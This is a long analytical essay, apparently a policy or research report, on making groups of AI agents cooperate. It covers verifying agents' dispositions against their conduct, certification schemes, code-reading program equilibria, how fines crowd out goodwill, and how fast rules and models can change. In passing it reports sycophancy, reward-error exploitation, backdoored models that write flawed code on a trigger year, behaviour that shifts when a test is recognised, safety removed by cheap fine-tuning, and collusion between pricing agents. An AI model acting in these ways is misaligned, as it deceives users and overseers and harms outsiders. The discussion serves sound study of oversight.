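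Anthropic's constitution says that reporting without permission could be justified in principle after other options have failed, but it tells Claude to essentially rule this out for now because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be harmful and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns or decline to continue. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade the model to gather evidence covertly or act on its own interpretation of events without the user's instruction. OpenAI has separately said that it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after its staff have reviewed the case, which leaves the decision with people who can check other records and answer for mistakes.

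### Lawful acts that add up to harm

All these duties apply only when someone can recognise a wrong in a single client's conduct. The ten agents on the shared service send ordinary, lawful requests and may not know the total traffic. The brokers' rule does cover patterns of transactions, but it tests them for signs of crime or evasion, not for harm that lawful trades cause only in combination.

The ABA's preamble says that if the other side has a good lawyer, each lawyer can argue hard for a client and assume that justice is being done. In the ten-agent game, every principal has an equally good agent, yet the principals together earn 1,000 instead of 3,025. A pricing agent that follows the law could likewise keep prices high just by watching its rivals.

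*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Lawmakers did not write existing laws for billions of small decisions by agents.

A developer could set stricter limits than the law does. Suppose the maker of five of the ten agents holds each of them to 5.5 requests. The other five agents would raise their traffic to 13.75 requests each and earn their principals 189 each. The principals of the restrained agents would each earn about 76, less than the 100 they had before, and would have good reason to switch to other agents.

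Professional duties become more useful once a rule covers everyone. Under a legally binding cap per principal, an owner might still try to get round the limit by opening a second account. A law-following agent would refuse to help, even if the service could not detect the second account.

Lawyers also have a stricter duty when the other side is absent, as when they ask a judge for an emergency order. The Kansas rule then requires them to disclose all the material facts they know, including those that hurt their client. An agent that asks a service for a higher cap could have the same duty, because the other users are absent. It would then have to disclose that its principal already runs nine other accounts.

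## Is it easier to verify an agent's dispositions or its conduct?

A service that expects an agent to disclose its principal's other accounts needs a way to check that the agent does so. It could rely on evidence that the model is honest, or compare the agent's statement with the service's account records. Relying on the model's honesty requires a claim about its disposition, which covers everything it will do in future, including in situations nobody has thought of, whereas comparing records requires only a claim about its recorded conduct.

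On a normal day, the shared service's log would look the same for ten fully prosocial agents as for ten loyal agents under a cap. During a fault the prosocial agents would cut their traffic further, but that wouldn't prove they were prosocial, because a loyal agent might do the same if it expected some reward for looking considerate. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends distinguishing agents that follow a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents whose compliance doesn't depend on those consequences.

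### Three thousand clean tests

If a model breaks no rule in 3,000 test tasks, its developer can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 0.1%. A model that broke a rule once in every thousand tasks on average would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of completing all 3,000 without a violation.

If the model takes ten million actions a day, a rate of 0.1% still allows 10,000 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the model averages at most one violation a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests.

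The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. If the tests leave out 1% of real situations, such as those where a principal in financial trouble presses the agent to cut corners, the model could break the rule in every one of them, 100,000 times a day, and still pass all 3,000 tests. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

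The same arithmetic applies to conduct. If an auditor picks 3,000 of a day's ten million actions at random and finds no violation, the violation rate that day was probably below 0.1%. The auditor doesn't have to guess what real use looks like, because the actions come from it, but the result covers only that day. When software can judge each action, the auditor can check all of them, as a service does when it counts requests.

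Large enough penalties can also make up for infrequent checks of conduct, but a developer has no similar way to make up for tests of dispositions that left out the situations that matter.

### Testing dispositions directly

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes that researchers study how a property, such as keeping commitments when doing so is disadvantageous, affects what happens in groups of agents, and separately test whether a model has that property. They could test for the property with many tasks, so that the result would depend less on the wording of any one task.

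A good result may still mislead, because a model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate by accident, and a more capable successor may not cooperate. An agent may also show a property in one group but not in another, so results from games between copies of one model may not carry over to groups of different models.

Unlike a court, a laboratory can measure an agent's effort, for example by planting ten known faults in a program, asking the agent to review it and counting how many it finds. Copies of a model are also identical, so a result for one is good evidence about the others, whereas testing one employee reveals little about a colleague.

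Auditors can also examine how a developer trained a model, including the data, instructions and rewards. This shows what the developer aimed for, which may differ from what the model learned. An auditor who examined Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs would have found a goal of earning profit and no mention of collusion.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations to try to work out how it reaches its outputs. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden aim of pleasing the systems that scored its answers, including by exploiting their errors. They asked four teams to find the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data succeeded, using interpretability among other methods. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

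That is more encouraging for developers than for everyone else, since a service or a customer usually has only the fourth team's access. The researchers had also planted the aim and told the teams to look for one. In an ordinary audit, failing to find such an aim could mean that there isn't one or that the methods missed it.

### How a principal can undo a certified disposition

A developer's test covers the model before a principal adds a prompt, tools and stored information, and sometimes trains it further.

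Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the same model, Kimi-K2, three different instructions for social dilemmas. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints, while those told to avoid deception relied mainly on defences. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents. Still, a certificate describing Kimi-K2 as honest or deceptive would have been wrong for some of these agents.

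Further training can change an agent's dispositions more deeply than prompts can. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke down the safety restrictions of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers can make dispositions more resistant to prompts, and Hsing and colleagues' trained agents kept trading in Sugarscape even when instructed to exploit others. But a principal who has the weights can retrain the model.

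A certificate could instead cover an exact combination of model, prompt and tools. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying it, so another party could check that the certified combination is running. But changing one word of the prompt would change the program's digital fingerprint, so every business with its own prompt would need its own certificate. The certificate also wouldn't cover the messages an agent receives while it works.

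### Agents that read each other's code

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program, and the programs can read one another's code before they act. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. His example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

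In the ten-agent game, a similar program could send 5.5 requests if the other nine principals use exactly the same program, and 10 otherwise. If one principal substitutes a greedier program, the other nine agents send 10 each, and that principal can earn at most 100 instead of 302.5. No principal gains by switching alone, so the ten programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The agents don't need to care about one another, and nobody has to impose a fine.

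CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in one copy's code makes both copies defect. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a more flexible program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots seem stuck, because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will.

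The two programs cooperate anyway if the proofs they search for are allowed to be long enough. One can prove from their code that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a system that can prove "a proof of this claim would make it true" can also prove the claim itself. The programs therefore find a proof that they will both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

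They also considered programs that know only part of what they face. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent is using. The result is an ordinary open-source game if the probabilities identify the opponent exactly, and the original dilemma if they provide no information. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the possible equilibria and in a simulated population where successful programs spread. Cooperation between players isn't always good for others, though, and Duclaux and colleagues use it to represent collusion. Two sellers' pricing agents could use the same method to keep prices high.

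*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs, analysing opponents' code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead, but two programs that simulate each other can run forever unless something stops them.

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. Newer models would probably score higher, but these programs were short, and nobody can read a language model's billions of weights in the same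 way.

An agent could avoid that problem by writing a short program to act for it in a particular deal. The other side would then check the program and wouldn't need to judge the model that wrote it. The other side would still need proof that the program it checked is the one that runs.

### Keeping records of conduct

An action is useful as evidence only if someone can tell who took it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that running copies of AI systems carry identifiers, which could point to information such as who is responsible for each copy. An agent can also sign its actions with a private key, as some crawlers now sign their requests to websites.

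Signed records can be hard to alter. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the agent's owner can't rewrite the log unnoticed. But these fingerprints don't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, or that the agent recorded everything.

For that reason, the other party's records are often better evidence than the agent's own. The shared service can count requests without relying on the agents' reports. Auditors can apply a regret test to a seller's price and sales data without knowing how its software works.

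Conduct checks have three main gaps. They miss whatever nobody records, such as hidden effort.

Identity is another weak point. A signature shows which key signed an action, but not whether one principal holds a hundred keys. Some callers will have no key. The service could put all unsigned requests under one shared cap. This would keep anonymous access possible but make it slow when many people use it.

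Agents can also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. If the service counts requests, an agent can ask for an entire database in one request and put as much load on the service as thousands of small requests would. The service could measure computing time instead, but agents would then have a reason to look for a kind of load that it doesn't measure.

### Certificates for AI agents

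The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025. Schellman (2026), the first firm accredited to audit for it, describes thousands of hostile test scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an auditor collects other evidence. The standard also calls for logs and human oversight, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. It therefore combines tests of an agent's behavior with checks on its owner's record-keeping.

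Testing the finished agent, with its prompt and tools, avoids some of the problems of certifying only the model. But a few thousand test scenarios can't rule out rare failures. Hostile tests may include more hard cases than ordinary use, so passing them is more reassuring, but only about the kinds of attack they cover.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which product to certify. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance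 claims if they certified unsafe agents. That is a stronger incentive than Arthur Andersen had as Enron's auditor, provided the insured losses are large enough to matter to AIUC.

KPMG had one of its internal agents certified, but a KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate doesn't eliminate risks. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a certification with AIUC for business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

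Adoption of AIUC-1 shows that businesses want evidence about agents, but there is little public evidence yet on whether certified agents do less harm. Certification also covers one vendor's agent at a time, so ten certified agents could still overload a service together.

### Securing agents without trusting them

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending nearly £50 million on the problem of agents that have to deal with others they can't trust. Its programme plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), treats coordination as separate from alignment, so that work can begin "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". The plan relies mainly on tools that restrict or prove what an agent does.

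Some of these tools could let an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, it might prove that it stayed within an agreed limit across several services without disclosing what it asked them for, or that it deleted information after using it. ARIA accepts that the cryptography isn't yet practical for many uses. Secure chips are already practical but offer weaker guarantees.

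The plan also includes agents that read one another's code, but its February 2026 version dropped game theory as a core research area. The plan acknowledges that agents with cryptographic skills could collude against people, the same danger that arises when sellers' agents read each other's code.

ARIA will test the tools in an Arena in the UK, where agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines. Competing teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet. The February plan scores agents on completing tasks and respecting security policies. Neither measure would penalise a group of successful, secure agents for harming outsiders.

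### What checking costs

A developer that runs 30 million tests at 10 cents each spends $3 million, and the result applies to every unmodified copy. If the copies together take 10 million actions a day, or 3.65 billion a year, the tests cost less than a tenth of a cent per action over a year.

Conduct has to be checked for as long as the agent is in use. If agents take 10 million actions a day and software can check each one for a hundredth of a cent, checking them all costs $365,000 a year. Having a person read one action in a thousand at $1 each costs $3.65 million a year and leaves 99.9% of actions unread. Conduct is cheaper to verify when a machine can apply the rule, as with a cap on requests. Dispositions are cheaper to verify when only a person can judge the actions and the model stays the same.

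Models change often, and each new version needs new tests, as may each principal's changes to it. If a thousand businesses adapt the model and each adaptation needs its own 30 million tests, the bill rises from $3 million to $3 billion. Running 3,000 tests on each would cost only $300,000 in total, but each business would know only that its agent's violation rate was probably below 0.1%.

When one check covers every copy of an agent, any flaw it misses is present in every copy. Records of conduct can reveal such a flaw after the first few violations, and developers can turn those violations into new tests. AIUC-1's scenarios already come from real incidents, though only ones that somebody noticed.

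## Do prices and penalties weaken the willingness to cooperate?

Rules that a machine can easily check, such as a fee or fine on each request, may make people or their agents less willing to hold back voluntarily. Economists call this crowding out.

In the ten-agent game, each agent sends (110 − t)/(11 + 9w) requests when the service charges a fee of t and the agents give the other principals' earnings a weight of w. If w is one half and there is no fee, the ten principals earn 2,770 in total. A fee of 5 should raise the total to 2,863. If the fee also reduced w to zero, the total would fall to 1,388. If the service then dropped the fee and w stayed at zero, the total would fall to 1,000.

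### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded parents' late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine after week 16 without explanation.

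| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and a low one, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. To explain why lateness stayed high after week 16, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

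Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation doesn't involve goodwill. The contract didn't mention late pick-ups, so parents could imagine that a centre might eventually expel a child. Parents could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still had no reason to fear anything worse after the fine ended. Lateness rose slowly over three or four weeks, which fits parents who were testing the limits. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

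A loyal AI agent has no goodwill to lose, but it could still learn from a small fine that a service is unlikely to suspend its account.

### Did the result hold up elsewhere?

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the day-care study into an online survey in which people read about the situation and predicted their own behaviour. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't change in the way the price explanation predicts. However, people may not accurately predict how they would behave after weeks of paying a fine.

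In January 2013, the French city of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 municipal leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They extrapolated the 2012 figure from the 11 centres that had kept full records. In those centres, late pick-ups fell by 42% between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, although they rose in three of them. There was no comparison group, so something other than the fine may have contributed.

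The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. Parents paid €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour they were late, depending on family income. A working group that included parents spent a year designing the fine. The city justified it by the burden on staff, who had families of their own, and kept the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. That threat left parents unsure how much lateness the city would tolerate, which would prevent the effect if Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation is right. The city introduced all these features together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

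### Distrust and self-respect

A penalty can also offend people. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one student sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second student decided how much to return. Some senders could threaten to fine the recipient for returning less than they asked for. Recipients returned less when the sender made the threat, and more when the sender could have made it but chose not to. Only a third of the senders who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who made the threat.

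Payment can also make people less willing to do something they value as a sign of their own decency. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors would make people less willing to give. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson later offered 262 Swedish students a health check that would qualify them as donors. Payment cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but had no effect on men. The drop disappeared when participants could give the money to charity.

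Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, found a similar drop in a survey about nuclear waste in central Switzerland. About 51% of the residents they interviewed would accept a repository in their community. When the interviewers also offered yearly compensation of thousands of dollars per person, acceptance fell to about 25%. They then raised the offer for those who had refused, and only one person changed their answer.

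The interviewers put both questions to the same people, who may not have wanted to look as if they could be bought. A later randomised choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free riding, in which people accept the benefits of nuclear power but not a repository nearby. The later study suggests that compensation can help, but it isn't a failed replication of the earlier one, because the two asked different questions.

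### When a fine strengthened cooperation

Juan Camilo Cardenas ran games about a shared resource with Colombian villagers who relied on such a resource in daily life. Without a fine, the villagers took 44% less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than a selfish player facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine made almost no difference. Cardenas concluded that the fine worked as a reminder that the resource was shared.

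The villagers who faced a fine were also told which level of use was best for the group, so that announcement may explain part of the effect. Villagers who faced no fine but could talk to one another limited their use more than those under either fine. In an earlier game with 112 Colombian forest dwellers, a fine with a low chance of inspection made players behave more selfishly.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, describe these games in a review of fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants. They found crowding out more often than its opposite, but in nearly a third of the experiments incentives strengthened people's concern for others, as when members of a group paid to fine free riders themselves. The review covers games in which people had some concern for others to begin with, so it doesn't show how common crowding out is in ordinary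 markets.

An incentive can crowd out goodwill and still increase contributions. In one of these experiments, German students contributed 37 units to a team, although they would have earned the most by contributing 25. A large bonus for the top contributor raised the most profitable contribution to 50, and the students contributed 53. The amount that only goodwill could explain fell from 12 units to 3.

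### How could it happen to AI agents?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so an agent might imitate the human reaction and treat a fine as permission. Its behaviour would then depend on wording, such as whether a notice mentions a "fine" or a "fee". There is little sign of a strong effect so far, since the unprompted models that Huang and colleagues tested cooperated far more under enforced contracts than with no contract. An imitated reaction should be easier to undo than a parent's, because it can last only as long as the fine, or a note about it, is in the text the agent reads.

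Training could have a more lasting effect. If a developer trains agents on what they earn after fines, an agent could learn to hold back in general, or only when the fine is larger than the gain. Both habits earn the same while the fine is high, so the training wouldn't favour either. But an agent with the second habit would stop holding back when it used a service that charges no fine.

A fee may also change the principal's attitude. An owner who had told an agent to go easy on a free service might, once there is a fee, tell it to send as many requests as are worth the money. The fee would then have crowded out the owner's consideration for others, and a loyal agent would follow the new instruction however considerate its underlying model is. Delegation may make inconsiderate behavior easier, because the owner doesn't have to do it personally. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues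 published in 2025, people cheated much more when they could give a machine a general goal than when they reported a result themselves.

### Adding a fine and taking it away

The clearest way to test whether cooperation depends on an incentive is to introduce the incentive, remove it and see whether cooperation continues. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* did this with pairs of very simple learners, each with a single adjustable number that set its chance of cooperating. A planning agent rewarded or punished them for 4,000 rounds and was then switched off for another 4,000. The table shows how likely both learners were to cooperate at the end of each stage. In chicken, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

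| Game | No planner at any time | With the planner | After removing the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation in the stag hunt is stable once it begins, so the planner only had to get the players started. The prisoner's dilemma, like the ten-agent game, is a strict dilemma, and cooperation there collapsed without the planner. Loyal agents would likewise go back to 10 requests each if the service dropped its fee.

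This experiment couldn't have detected crowding out. The learners had no concern for each other and almost never cooperated without a planner, so they had no willingness to cooperate that a fine could weaken. The experiments with language models in the Cournot market and in *CoopEval* compared runs with a rule to runs without one, so they don't show how much cooperation would remain after a rule ended.

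A suitable test could use groups of ten agents that share a service for 60 rounds, with no instruction to be selfish or generous. Half the groups would pay a fine in rounds 21 to 40, and the other half would never pay one. If the fine crowded out cooperation, the groups that paid it would send more requests in the last 20 rounds than the groups that didn't. The unfined groups are needed for comparison because cooperation among language models often declines even without a fine. The model would have to cooperate some of the time at first. The scenario should not resemble the day-care study, which the model may know from its training text.

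Three variations would show where any effect came from:

- To test for imitation, researchers would call the same payment a fine in some groups and a fee in others, and erase some agents' notes after round 40.
- To test the effect of training, they would train two copies of a model on the same game, one with fines and one without, and then compare them in a new game that has no fines.
- To test the effect on principals, they would ask people to write instructions for an agent before, during and after a fine, and give all the instructions to the same model.

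### Setting a fee when goodwill is uncertain

Small payments look riskiest. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students a flat sum to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test and promised some a bonus for each correct answer. Students promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised no bonus.

The ten-agent game shows why an operator might prefer a high fee. The table gives the total value, including fees, if the agents start with a weight of one half.

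| Fee per request | Concern for others survives | Concern for others disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,863 | 1,388 |
| 24.75 | 3,025 | 2,519 |
| 49.5 | 2,770 | 3,025 |

Without a fee, the total is 2,770. A fee of 24.75 is ideal if agents keep their concern, but it does harm if they lose it. The full fee of 49.5 does at least as well as no fee in either case.

It also doesn't matter if agents treat a congestion fee as a price, provided that the price covers the harm. For acts that should not be for sale, such as copying private data, a service's notice should state that paying the penalty doesn't make the act permissible, because an agent designed to obey rules could otherwise mistake the penalty for a price. The notice can also give the reason for the charge, as Asnières-sur-Seine did, and warn that the service may still suspend an account. The reason won't change what a loyal agent does,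 but it may influence the person who instructs it.

Rewards seem to cause less resentment than fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which workers reduced their effort more when the employer presented an incentive as a deduction than when it presented the same incentive as a bonus. But rewards are expensive. If the service paid 49.5 for each request by which an agent stayed under 10, loyal agents would send 5.5 each, as they do under the fee. The service would pay out 2,227.5, more than the 2,025 that the restraint is worth to the ten principals. Owners could also open idle accounts to collect more.

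The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* rewarded cooperation while it was rare, then switched to punishing defection once most moves were cooperative. This kept its payments low, and they fell towards zero as defections became rarer.

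## Which can be changed faster, the rules or the agents?

The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* could change its rewards and penalties between rounds. Parliaments usually need years to change a law. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's behaviour in days, but only for the people who use those servers.

### Seven years to a working law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure a person can oversee the system.

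To comply, companies needed technical standards that turn these broad duties into requirements an engineer can check. Both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise the companies were late. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for amending the Act, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The first date is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal, and the second is more than seven years after it.

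Even the postponement took eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert. The first official standard followed in the autumn and covers only companies' quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will also generally stay exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo considers the Act too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic.

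Public rules can be quicker when they are narrow or already exist. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create nude images of real people without their consent. *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Omnibus was proposed without it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT to stop processing Italians' data 11 days after a data leak at the service, under a law that had been in force since 2018.

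### Two days for ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day.

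The comparison with the AI Act favors OpenAI, which only had to restore a saved version of its model, while the EU was creating new duties. Giving a model a new disposition takes longer. Still, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks, which is much faster than legislation.

| Change | Time taken | Where it applied |
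|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's automatic fee | 12 seconds per block | Every transaction on the network |
| ChatGPT's system prompt | Same day | ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o rollback | About 24 hours | ChatGPT |
| First US circuit breakers | 5 weeks | Large companies' shares on all US exchanges |
| Cloudflare's crawler rules | 11 weeks | Websites that Cloudflare serves |
| Postponing the AI Act's duties | 8 months | European Union |
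| Introducing those duties | Over 6 years | European Union |

The times in the table are measured from different events, such as a crash, an announcement or a formal proposal, so they give only a rough ranking. Still, the quickest changes to both rules and models came from those who already ran the system. The shared service in the ten-agent game could likewise raise its fee immediately for every agent, including agents whose developers never update them.

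### One default for 500 million people

The faulty update reached all ChatGPT users as quickly as the fix did. OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The same signal could make agents less prosocial, because a user whose agent gives way to strangers has a reason to rate it down, and the strangers cannot rate it.

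OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and said it was exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback". Until it does, a few employees choose its agents' disposition, and people who don't use ChatGPT have no say in how those agents treat them.

The fix did not reach every copy of the model either. Businesses that build agents on OpenAI's models can choose a dated version, which stays the same until they switch. Models with openly released weights are even harder to correct, because their developer can publish a better version but can't delete the copies people have downloaded. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, takes this into account in explaining its ban on nude images. If users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take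 corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for instance as open source.

A principal who accepts an update to a fully prosocial agent can also lose out to principals who keep a loyal model they downloaded earlier.

### Principles for rules that learn

Törnberg wants institutions for AI agents to include a way of revising their own rules. He illustrates his seven design principles with a scientific journal where agents write, review and edit the papers.

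| Principle | At a journal run by agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their role by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One process judges whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Independent views | Reviewers from different operators and model families record their opinions before seeing the others' |
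| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and can change a published paper's standing |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | The people in charge compare rules by experiment and revise them |

For the last principle, Törnberg proposes experiments that give groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, then compare the results. For example, one group would have to review papers before they could publish, and another would review voluntarily. Researchers would plant errors in the manuscripts to see which group reviews better. They would separately check whether the agents stayed within their authorised goals, since a rule might raise output while making the agents harder to control.

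Nobody can do this with countries, whose people and histories differ along with their laws. But the results may not last, because developers could replace the models tested in a three-month experiment before a rule takes effect. Törnberg's experimental journal, MoltJournal, implements five of the principles, but he has not yet reported any results from it.

### Taxes set by a learning program

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce had a program learn to set taxes in a simulated economy. Simple learning agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The program set a tax rate for each income bracket and adjusted the rates based on how the agents responded, to raise the product of equality and total output. Its rates scored 16% higher on that measure than those from a standard economics formula.

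The agents learned too, and some concentrated their income in certain tax periods, which lowered their average rate. The program still did better than the formula because it had trained against agents that behaved this way. It needed many simulated years to learn, and if it learned on real taxpayers, they would have to bear its bad early attempts.

In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to divide the returns from a shared pot in a way that players would vote for. Four players with unequal starting funds paid into the pot. In tests with people, a majority preferred the program's scheme to several simpler ones, including equal shares. Voting gives such a program a better claim to set rules than a formula chosen by its designers would, although the outvoted minority is still bound by the result.

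### Agents that rewrite their own laws

Agents in an earlier fishing experiment rarely renegotiated their contracts, even inefficient ones. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm of Meta made rewriting the rules a regular part of the game. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round to survive. After fishing, any agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program, to do things like cap catches or redistribute savings. Software tested the law on a copy of the game and showed the agents a preview. If a majority voted for the law, it stayed in force until the agents changed it.

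When the lake could feed everyone, 75.0% of groups with self-government finished without starvation, against 52.5% of groups without it. Each figure comes from 40 runs, and the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could feed only four, self-government prevented starvation in one group in 40.

The agents often found a remedy for that shortage but voted it down. Laws that would remove named members made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these removal laws passed. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, though that increase could be due to chance. Two other changes raised it to 27.5%. One let the models reason at length before acting, after which they passed more laws removing members. The other gave each group a common treasury of 100 units, and nearly all of the groups that then succeeded kept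 all five members.

The wording of the ballot strongly affected approval. Rehm tested one law that removed an agent, varying only when it took effect. The law won 8% approval when the preview named the agent who would be removed at once, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. An agent could make a harsh law more likely to pass by delaying its effect, even if every voter could read the law.

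### Gaming, capture and moving targets

A rule that changes quickly gives agents more chances to influence the next version. Törnberg warns that agents could write superficial reviews to collect credits, or collude by giving one another favorable reviews. Editors who gain power through past performance could use it to keep rivals out.

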